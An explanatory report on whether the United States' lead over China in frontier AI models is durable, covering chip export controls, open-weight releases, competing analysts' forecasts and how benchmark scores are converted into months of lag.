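# Is the United States' Lead in Frontier AI Models Durable?

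## What leading in AI means

The United States and China make the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and automated research tools. The American models are the strongest. On 3 December 2026, the top-scoring model available to the public was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. The best model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level Anthropic had reached about three months earlier.

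A lot of money and policy depends on whether the US lead lasts. American firms spent an estimated $490 billion on AI in 2025, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), and Washington restricts chip sales to China partly to preserve the lead. But people often disagree about what leading means. Some mean having the best model, while others mean having the cheapest useful one, the most chips or the most customers. They also disagree about what it would take for a lead to last.

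### Making a model and running it

A model is a computer program built around a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by running billions or trillions of examples through it and adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. Training the most advanced models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at a given date, so a model can lose that status when a better one comes out.

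Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and developers charge by the million tokens. A developer does most of the training before release but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. JPMorganChase points out that serving millions of users over a model's lifetime can take more resources than building it.

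Compute is the processing capacity available for both jobs, measured by the number of AI chips or their combined performance. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that feeds them data fast enough, and very few firms make it. Governments can therefore restrict supply through export controls, which require a licence to sell listed chips and chipmaking tools or to give access to them.

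Developers also choose how much of a model to release. Customers can reach a closed model only through the products or paid interfaces of its developer or the developer's partners. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take them back after publishing them. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already selling access to it through the online marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot.

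Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Most open-weight developers withhold their training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Open-source licences also normally place few conditions on users, whereas Kimi K3's licence requires businesses that offer the model as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Willison gave Moonshot credit for sticking to "open weight" in its own materials.

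Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is cheap, and it works even when the stronger model is closed, because the trainer needs only its outputs. It requires a stronger model to exist already, so it helps followers far more than leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models, and Beijing rejects the accusation as baseless, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

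Comparing models requires benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Artificial Analysis publishes two that are easy to confuse. Its Intelligence Index suits comparisons between new models, but the tests behind it change from version to version. Its Progress Index keeps a common scale over time, which is why Raschka used it to count months. The same model can have very different scores on the two indexes, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does with 55 on one and 337 on the other.

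### Four kinds of lead

The simplest way to lead in AI is to have the best model, and the United States does. This lead matters most where the hardest tasks are also the valuable or dangerous ones. Anthropic's Mythos, for instance, could find software vulnerabilities that the best human experts had missed, and JPMorganChase sees its release in April 2026 as a step that could widen the gap between countries' cyber capabilities overnight. Having the best model may matter less for everyday work. The bank's analysts think leaderboard gaps often overstate differences in real use, where much depends on the tools around the model and how well a firm adapts it to the job.

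A country can also lead by running good-enough models cheaply, as measured by the price per token or, better, per finished task. JPMorganChase argues that in most applications a model 90 percent as capable and dramatically cheaper will beat a frontier model that fewer users can afford. The 90 percent figure is illustrative, not measured, and the argument depends on how many buyers have work that a slightly weaker model can do.

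Leading in AI can also mean having more chips, and the buildings and power supplies to run them. According to figures JPMorganChase published in May 2026, the United States had 53.7 gigawatts of installed data-centre capacity, nearly 1.7 times China's 31.9. Those figures cover all data centres, whatever hardware they hold. Because export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, the American lead in AI computing power is probably larger than the ratio suggests. However, a Chinese company can also use chips it doesn't own by renting time on machines in a third country.

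The last kind of lead is in productization, which means turning a model into something that people or firms use regularly and pay for. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that OpenAI built from several models, including GPT-5, along with a chat window, web access and connections to other software. A country could lead in use but trail badly in revenue. JPMorganChase reports an estimate that worldwide downloads of Chinese models caught up with those of American models in 2025, but a download by itself earns the developer nothing.

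In October 2026, the United States had the better model, but China sold one close to it for much less. When the Chinese company Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

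Kimi was also cheaper than Opus per task, which matters because token prices can mislead when two models may use very different numbers of tokens on the same job. Kimi cost $2.11 per task and Opus cost 2.8 times as much, according to 송 (2026), in an article for the South Korean news site Wikitree. Kimi was also slower and gave longer answers. Opus is the best American model but not the cheapest, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same per token as Kimi. In October, China's price advantage was real at the top of the range but much less clear further down.

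### The developers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three companies at the American frontier: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). It places xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia behind them. The three leaders don't release the weights of their best models. American open-weight models usually come from companies further behind, such as Meta, which released its Llama models this way. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and two days later Raschka ranked it the best American model available for download, but well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

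The Chinese field is more crowded, and its companies have more unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. The field also includes Moonshot, MiniMax and big technology companies, including Alibaba with its Qwen models, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. The commentator Gul says "dozens" of companies make competitive models, but that is a round number, and many of them are strong in one speciality, as ByteDance is in video, without being near the general frontier.

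DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax usually release their models' weights. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart of model scores from June 2026, links the narrowing gap between open and closed models to these companies' releases. Moonshot usually sells access first and publishes the weights about twelve days later, as it did with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Alibaba used to release the weights of its flagships too, but in November 2026 it withheld those of Qwen4-Max (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Most measurements of "the gap" compare open-weight models with closed ones. That comparison has been a fair stand-in for China against the United States only because the best Chinese models were open, so it becomes less accurate with each flagship that a Chinese company keeps closed.

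### From GPT-4 to the chip rule

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Meta, also an American company, followed in July with Llama 2, the best-known downloadable model of that year, which was far weaker. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4. Most people became aware of China as a competitor in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, according to Gul, and JPMorganChase describes the release as the moment when a largely unseen competition became public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model to date, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot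 AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and it rivalled Claude Fable 5, then among the most advanced American models, on key benchmarks. Washington had been widening its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, and on 19 November 2026 it extended them to rented computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that supply significant compute to Chinese companies.

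### Two senses of "durable"

Calling the American lead durable may mean that the gap in time will persist, so that next year and the year after, the best Chinese model will still trail the best American one by about as many months as it does now. Analysts can check this over time because they usually measure a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Raschka's three months is such a figure. A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability, and nobody knows it until the follower gets there. The two can differ widely. A follower that is three months behind by the backward measure may need a year to reach the leader's current capability if it runs short of chips, or three weeks if distillation goes well.

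"Durable" may also mean that being ahead continues to bring higher prices, more customers, scientific results or military strength. A lasting gap does not guarantee these benefits. The technology specialist Alvin W. Graylin told DW that for 98 percent of customers, a difference of one or two percent is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. If he is right, American companies could stay three months ahead indefinitely and find fewer and fewer people willing to pay for that lead. His price ratio looks too high for the present market, since Opus 5.5 cost two to three times as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and a smaller premium is easier to justify. His 98 percent figure is an opinion about customers, and their actual spending is better evidence.

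The newsletter Interconnects gives a reason to expect the opposite. It argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". On this view, the length of the gap matters less than how much models improve during it. A customer using a model three months behind would miss very little if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, that model may only help a programmer with a job that the newest one can finish alone.

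American companies can also keep some advantages after losing their technical lead. If a Chinese model matched theirs tomorrow, they would still have their customers, their revenue and most of the world's advanced chips, which a rival would have to win separately. The value of a lead depends on what the models are used for. A firm that wants its invoices summarised loses almost nothing by waiting three months for a cheaper model, but a bank might lose a great deal if attackers can find flaws in its software three months before its own engineers can.

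## Three answers to whether the lead will last

Analysts who follow the rivalry mostly give one of three answers, though few fit neatly into one group. Some expect the United States to keep or widen its lead, because compute determines who has the best model and China is short of it. Others think China has caught up already, or soon will. A third group accepts that American models are better but doubts that this matters much, since cost, deployment and spread may matter more.

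### Compute decides, and China lacks it

In late July 2026, about two weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, asked Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, whether the United States would maintain or expand its advantage in AI capability over the next year. McGuire answered "Expand". Some news outlets were reporting at the time that the advantage had gone.

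This forecast starts from the premise that compute matters more than any other input to a model. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, whom the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) quotes, calls it "the single most important input to winning". A developer with more chips can train larger models and test more ideas before settling on one. It can also serve more customers, whose payments buy more chips. Wang (2026), in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, adds talent to this cycle, because American labs' money and compute attract researchers from around the world, including many from China.

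The next premise is that China cannot make enough good chips for itself. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade, and possibly far longer, to come close to competing with the leading American ones. CEPA, a Washington think tank, stresses volume, noting that the Chinese company Huawei can get only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can produce. CEPA takes this side even though it describes the two countries' models as close to parity. It concludes that, because the models are so close, compute will decide the contest, which America can still win "for now".

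McGuire argues that China stays close despite its shortage of chips by borrowing from the United States. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American labs by distillation. McGuire told Froman that distillation spares Chinese labs a large part of a very expensive training process, but that they still need a lot of compute for the rest. K3 is also so large that even running it takes specialised chips, almost all of them from American firms. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology as it tries to keep up.

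The United States can cut off Chinese AI companies that rely on its technology, and McGuire thinks it should. He wants Washington to bar American businesses from dealing with these companies, American cloud firms from hosting Chinese models, and anyone from running those models on American chips. McGuire expected some such ban within a year, so the forecast of a wider lead is partly a forecast about policy. The November rule on rented computing was a step in that direction because it covers data centres in third countries such as Thailand.

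In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both distillation and the evasion of export controls. It says they should act quickly because developers increasingly use AI to help train new AI. If that continues, a lead in compute could reinforce itself, because the company with the best model and the most chips to run it on would have the most help in building the next one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, since its models are among those that Chinese labs allegedly distil.

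McGuire wants a wide lead partly for safety reasons. While China is close behind, American politicians will resist any rule that might slow American companies, and Chinese developers will cut corners because catching up looks possible. A bigger lead would give Washington time to write good rules.

### Why Dan Wang changed his mind

Wang used to think China had the better long-run prospects. His essay contrasts a "lawyerly society", the United States, which protects inventions and fortunes, with an "engineering state", China, which builds big things fast. China's one giant constraint was compute, which it could overcome by learning to make leading chips or by persuading Washington to relax export controls. Wang thought China would then have almost every other advantage, including more electricity, more researchers and a better-coordinated effort to use AI throughout the economy.

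It would also have public support. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Silicon Valley has frightened Americans with talk of mass unemployment and extinction, which Chinese officials have avoided. Some Chinese researchers also believe that combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than concentrating on better models. Wang doesn't know whether they are right but thinks the strategy has a chance.

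Over the past year, though, Wang saw the compute gap keep widening. American labs get the newest chips, while Chinese labs have to rent or smuggle what they need. Beijing makes this harder by pressing them to buy Chinese chips and restricting purchases from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

Wang also gives more weight now to China's politics and economy. The people who run DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi know that the state could do to them what it did to Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, when regulators cracked down on his businesses in 2020. They also work in an economy with high unemployment and weak consumer spending. By mid-November, China's main share index had fallen 12 percent since the start of the year. The American market had risen about 10 percent, despite tariffs, higher energy prices and worries about jobs.

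Wang is less confident than McGuire. He puts the American lead at six to nine months and thinks Americans must settle their fears about AI if they want to pull further ahead. In both his old position and his new one, he takes compute to be China's main constraint. He changed his estimate of how hard that constraint will be to escape, so a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking should move him partway back toward his old view.

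### China has caught up, or soon will

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at AEI, responded to K3 in July 2026 with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the gap between the best Chinese and American models, conventionally put at six to eight months, had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap*). On Artificial Analysis's scoring, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very new. In *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Axios also measured the gap by how recently American models had led at K3's level, reporting that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the American frontier just weeks before.

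One release is weak evidence about the future, so the forecast that the lead will disappear rests on a trend. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the United States three years or more ahead in late 2022. The lead fell to months as Chinese companies improved their algorithms and became fast followers, and in July 2026 it seemed to fall to weeks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a smaller decline, in which a gap of 12 to 14 months shrank to two or three.

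Washington was tightening its chip controls throughout this period. If a shortage of compute held China back as much as McGuire believes, the gap should have grown. The Asia Society analysis adds that competitors can and will replicate even a breakthrough that looks decisive. It cites as precedent the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years.

McGuire replies that China kept up by copying and that Washington can make copying harder. People who think China has caught up therefore emphasize what Chinese labs can do on their own. Some of their best evidence comes from people who work for American companies. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called K3 "a very good model" and acknowledged that distillation could not explain its performance. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, called it "insanely good" in a post quoted by The Decoder. The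 Decoder also points to Google's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Bloomberg reported was months late because it kept missing performance targets. Google has no shortage of chips, so compute alone evidently doesn't guarantee a good model on time.

There are also signs that China can train large models without American hardware. The delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese-made chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this would have been "inconceivable in October 2022", when the American controls began. This suggests that the chip shortage is less severe than it was, though LongCat's size is not evidence that it was as good as the best American models.

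People often cite Stanford University's annual AI Index in support of this position too. *As the world debates the risks of AI*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Castillo (2026), includes Stanford's institute for human-centred AI among those who think China appears to be erasing the American lead this year. Futurism's account of the 2026 Index went further, declaring that China was "clearly taking the lead", partly because it publishes the most AI research. But a country can publish the most papers without having the best model, especially when the companies with the best models keep their methods secret.

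The newsletter Interconnects drew a milder conclusion than Fedasiuk from the same release. It estimated that K3 had cut the gap from a disputed six to nine months to roughly three to five. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile", which means the American lead could still last for some time.

Fedasiuk's position is also more complicated than his headline. Within days of K3's launch he told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." According to *US-Chinese AI model*, a commentary from the Mexican university UDLAP, he thinks the rivalry is shifting towards a worldwide competition over infrastructure. In October, in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, Fedasiuk (2026) still called America the world's supplier of advanced compute and wanted it to export that compute, though not to China. He and McGuire agree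 about who has the chips but disagree about how far ahead the chips have kept American models.

### The lead is real but does not settle the contest

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks the usual argument about who is winning wrongly assumes a single contest. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), he describes several contests where the Trump administration sees one race with a single finish line. Countries compete to build the most advanced models, to control the chips and data centres behind them, to set the standards the world uses, and to put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. An edge in one contest doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

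Kahl accepts that the United States leads in models and has a much larger lead in compute. But he thought the best American and Chinese models already differed only marginally in January 2026 for drafting text, translating documents, writing routine code or answering customers. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms sell the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology around the world and build it into machines.

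Kahl is still concerned about chip exports to China. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl thought the decision made a divided outcome more likely, because even if China never reaches the frontier, extra chips would help it develop and distribute models good enough for most buyers.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). But Chinese policymakers mainly want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, rather than AGI.

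Chan argues that scarcity has pushed Chinese companies in the same direction. Since they have fewer chips and less capital, they work hard on efficiency, for example by building "mixture-of-experts" models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Many release their weights, which wins users they could not have served themselves, and they can still earn some money after doing so. Chan explained in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to K3 after other companies begin hosting it.

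China's effort extends to physical machines, where its factories and supply chains are an advantage. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and AI for robots is a main target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. Chan acknowledges that American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but doubts they can match China at mass-producing the machines.

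All this matters more if most buyers don't need the best model. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) cites an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5 percent to OpenAI or Anthropic. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". A Brookings briefing recorded after K3's release drew a parallel with cars and consumer electronics, where Chinese products have taken market share from once-dominant American companies.

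JPMorganChase's Center for Geopolitics has turned the same idea into a scorecard. It compares the two countries on hardware, models, finance, energy, socioeconomic effects, and military and security uses, with government policy as a seventh dimension that affects the rest. Hardware is the clearest American advantage, though exposed supply chains and a widening energy gap limit it. The American advantage in finance is overwhelming, but the productivity gains that would justify the spending had not appeared in the wider economy by May 2026. The placements are the analysts' qualitative judgements.

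They conclude that the United States has a meaningful overall lead but that China is gaining in the dimensions "that are hardest to reverse". This is plausible for electricity, since power stations and grids take years to build. It is less obvious for the popularity of Chinese models, because developers who have switched to a cheap model can often switch again when a better or cheaper one comes out.

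Gul adds that because so many Chinese companies can build competitive models, there is "no single point of failure", and one or two could make serious mistakes without removing China from the frontier. Having so many companies also makes surprises more likely. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens processed through OpenRouter. LongCat reached OpenRouter's top three in the month of its release.

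Gul thinks several Chinese companies might each beat an American rival at something different, as ByteDance may already have done in video, so observers may be wrong to wait for one company to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI on everything. People who think compute will determine who leads will see a weakness in this, because it divides a small supply of chips among many competitors. The Chinese industry may be very hard to eliminate but still struggle to assemble enough compute in one place for the largest training runs.

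### Where the answers part

These disagreements come down to eight questions.

1. How far ahead are American models? Estimates from the second half of 2026 run from Fedasiuk's weeks to Wang's six to nine months. The answer may vary by skill, since McGuire cites a joint American and British government assessment that put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities specifically.

2. How do followers catch up, and can they go on doing so? McGuire stresses distillation and access to American chips. Chan accepts that both have helped but thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations of their own.

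3. Will China's shortage of AI chips last? Wang expects it to last a decade or more. Chan thinks export controls slow China down now but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run.

4. Can the United States keep building? China has added nearly ten times as much generating capacity since 2020, by Wang's figures. American companies have far more capital, but they also need enough electricity, and a public that will put up with the data centres.

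5. What does it cost to run the models? McGuire says K3 is not particularly cheap, because Moonshot's price of $3 per million tokens was higher than that of certain versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships. Artificial Analysis measured the cost per task instead, and found that K3 averaged $0.95, against $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

6. Will China's best models stay open? Chan's account of how they spread depends heavily on downloadable weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful ones are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

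7. Does wide use count for more than the best model? Even if cheap models handle 95 percent of companies' queries, the other 5 percent could include the most profitable work and the most dangerous.

8. How far does the American lead depend on other countries? The controls that McGuire wants to extend already rely on Dutch chipmaking machines staying out of China, and any cutoff has to work in places like Thailand.

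The strongest evidence against McGuire's view would be a Chinese model that matched the best American model of its time and was developed using only Chinese chips and no distillation. Such a model would also count against Wang's view, since he expects Chinese chips to remain uncompetitive for at least a decade. McGuire's forecast can be checked in late July 2027. If the gap had stayed the same by then, that would count against his forecast too, although he could fairly object if Washington had never enforced the cutoff he recommends.

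Fedasiuk's claim would look premature if American companies moved ahead again after K3 and Chinese companies took longer than before to follow. The broader case for a disappearing lead would weaken most if the gap widened as the controls on rented chips took effect. That case depends on China having caught up despite the controls, and a widening gap would suggest that the earlier controls had not fully cut off its access to chips.

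Kahl, Chan and JPMorganChase are harder to prove wrong, because China will nearly always be ahead in at least one of the many contests they can choose from. Their argument would be weaker if the contests turned out to be closely connected. Customers might keep paying a large premium for the best model even when a much cheaper one is almost as good. Or the best model might also help its owner pull ahead in chip design, robotics and cyber operations, in which case leading at the frontier would matter much more than they think.

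## How far ahead American models are

Analysts disagree about the size of the American lead partly because it varies by task. A Chinese model can be weeks behind at building web pages and half a year behind at breaking into computers. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how analysts convert test scores into months.

### From scores to months

An analyst computes a backward-looking gap by finding the date when the leader first reached the follower's score. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so the leader's best score rises in steps, and the follower's score usually falls between two of them.

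Kimi K3, for example, scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Anthropic had released those models 49 and 37 days before K3 came out in July 2026. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) therefore estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, with a best guess of about 1.5.

This kind of bracket depends on three launch dates. If Moonshot had tested K3 for another month before launch, both ends would have been a month higher, even with the same models. The other common method is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure how far apart the lines are in time. Using this method on the same index, scaling01 got 2.9 months, about twice as much. Trend lines depend less on any one launch, and they show whether the gap is growing. But they respond slowly to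 a real jump, so if K3 was one, 2.9 months is too high.

A backward-looking gap also grows by a day each day the follower releases nothing. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither Kimi nor Claude Fable 5.1, the American model it had matched, had changed. If the gap is measured at 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access, it is 52 days.

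American launch dates can mislead too. If a lab finishes a model in February and launches it in April, the United States had the model's capabilities two months earlier than the public record shows.

Analysts usually forecast a forward-looking gap by extending the follower's trend line to the leader's present score. This assumes the follower will keep improving at its past rate.

### CAISI's result for DeepSeek

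The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. On 1 May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

Its method comes from school testing. A raw exam mark mixes up how good the student is with how hard the questions were, and item response theory separates the two by estimating both at once. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

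p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gives equal weight to five subject areas (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to the benchmarks within each area.

CAISI then puts ability on a points scale, where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, or by about 14 using the conversion in a later CAISI report, a tenfold increase per 400 points.

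If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 60 percent of the time. On an easy task that DeepSeek solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 gets above 99 percent, a difference few users would notice. The difference on a whole benchmark is smaller than in the first example, because benchmarks mix tasks that both models solve with tasks that neither can.

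The American model closest to the level of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. But the results in DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

The disagreement is mostly about which tests to use. CAISI ran nine benchmarks on V4 Pro, and on six of them it trailed GPT-5.5 by seven percentage points or less. On the other three it trailed by 33 to 39 points:

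- ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles: 46 percent against 79.
- PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language: 44 percent against 78.
- CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges: 32 percent against 71.

DeepSeek had not reported results on any of these three. CAISI built two of them and keeps PortBench private, so outsiders cannot check whether it favours American models. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking set and estimated the full score statistically. Because ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test run on V4 Pro, it counted as much as three mathematics contests combined.

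CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. That rules out picking tests because DeepSeek failed them, but it doesn't show that CAISI gave each skill the right weight. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. DeepSeek had more discretion than CAISI because it chose which results to publish. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to how V4 Pro handles unfamiliar work, though a different but equally reasonable set of tests could easily change that estimate by a couple of months.

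CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a gap of six months, down from eight in the previous report. But CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak areas, and added a new hacking test, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much China caught up between April and June.

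### Why 2.7 percent says little

Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 39 rating points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The ratings come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

In Arena's ratings, as in chess ratings, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A 39-point lead multiplies them by 10^(39/400), or about 1.25, so voters should prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models were equal.

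The 2.7 percent figure is nearly meaningless because it divides those 39 points by a rating of roughly 1,450, on a scale with no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, voters would still prefer the leader 56 percent of the time, but the percentage would fall to 1.6.

The 56 percent measures something narrower than general capability, because visitors to the site mostly judge answers they can assess by reading. They may have no strong preference between two polite emails, and they are unlikely to find out which model can complete a ten-hour programming job.

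### Epoch AI's longer record

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the two countries for longer. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory, but it estimates both how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. For every day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal.

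On this measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. The newest models in the dataset date from December 2025, so the average describes the past three years better than the present.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. That figure depends on a lenient rule for catching up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the runs. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap in the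 same data rose to six months.

### What the tests of Kimi K3 showed

K3 did very well on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, beating Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. None tested cyber skills or long documents, and there was little mathematics. The Intelligence Index has a similar emphasis, with agentic tasks and short coding problems making up 58 percent of its weight.

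K3's results on independent tests were mixed. It came first on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages. It also matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. This matters because faster kernels make AI research cheaper. On FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard math problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

A broader index produced a larger gap. Epoch had not yet given K3 an ECI score, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one of 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The trend lines gave a gap of 6.1 months. Tests of the same model in the same week can support both Ryan Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" and the half-year lag he was disputing.

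The forward-looking estimates were longer still. They projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. By converting Anthropic's own figures, scaling01 estimated its ECI at about 161. China's overall trend line was projected to reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90 percent range of roughly nine to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend line was projected to reach it in late December 2026, a gap of 8.6 months. Mythos Preview was so far above earlier models that a follower could match what American labs had sold in February and still need most of a year to catch up with it.

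K3 was weakest at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models averaged step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had done so in six and seven.

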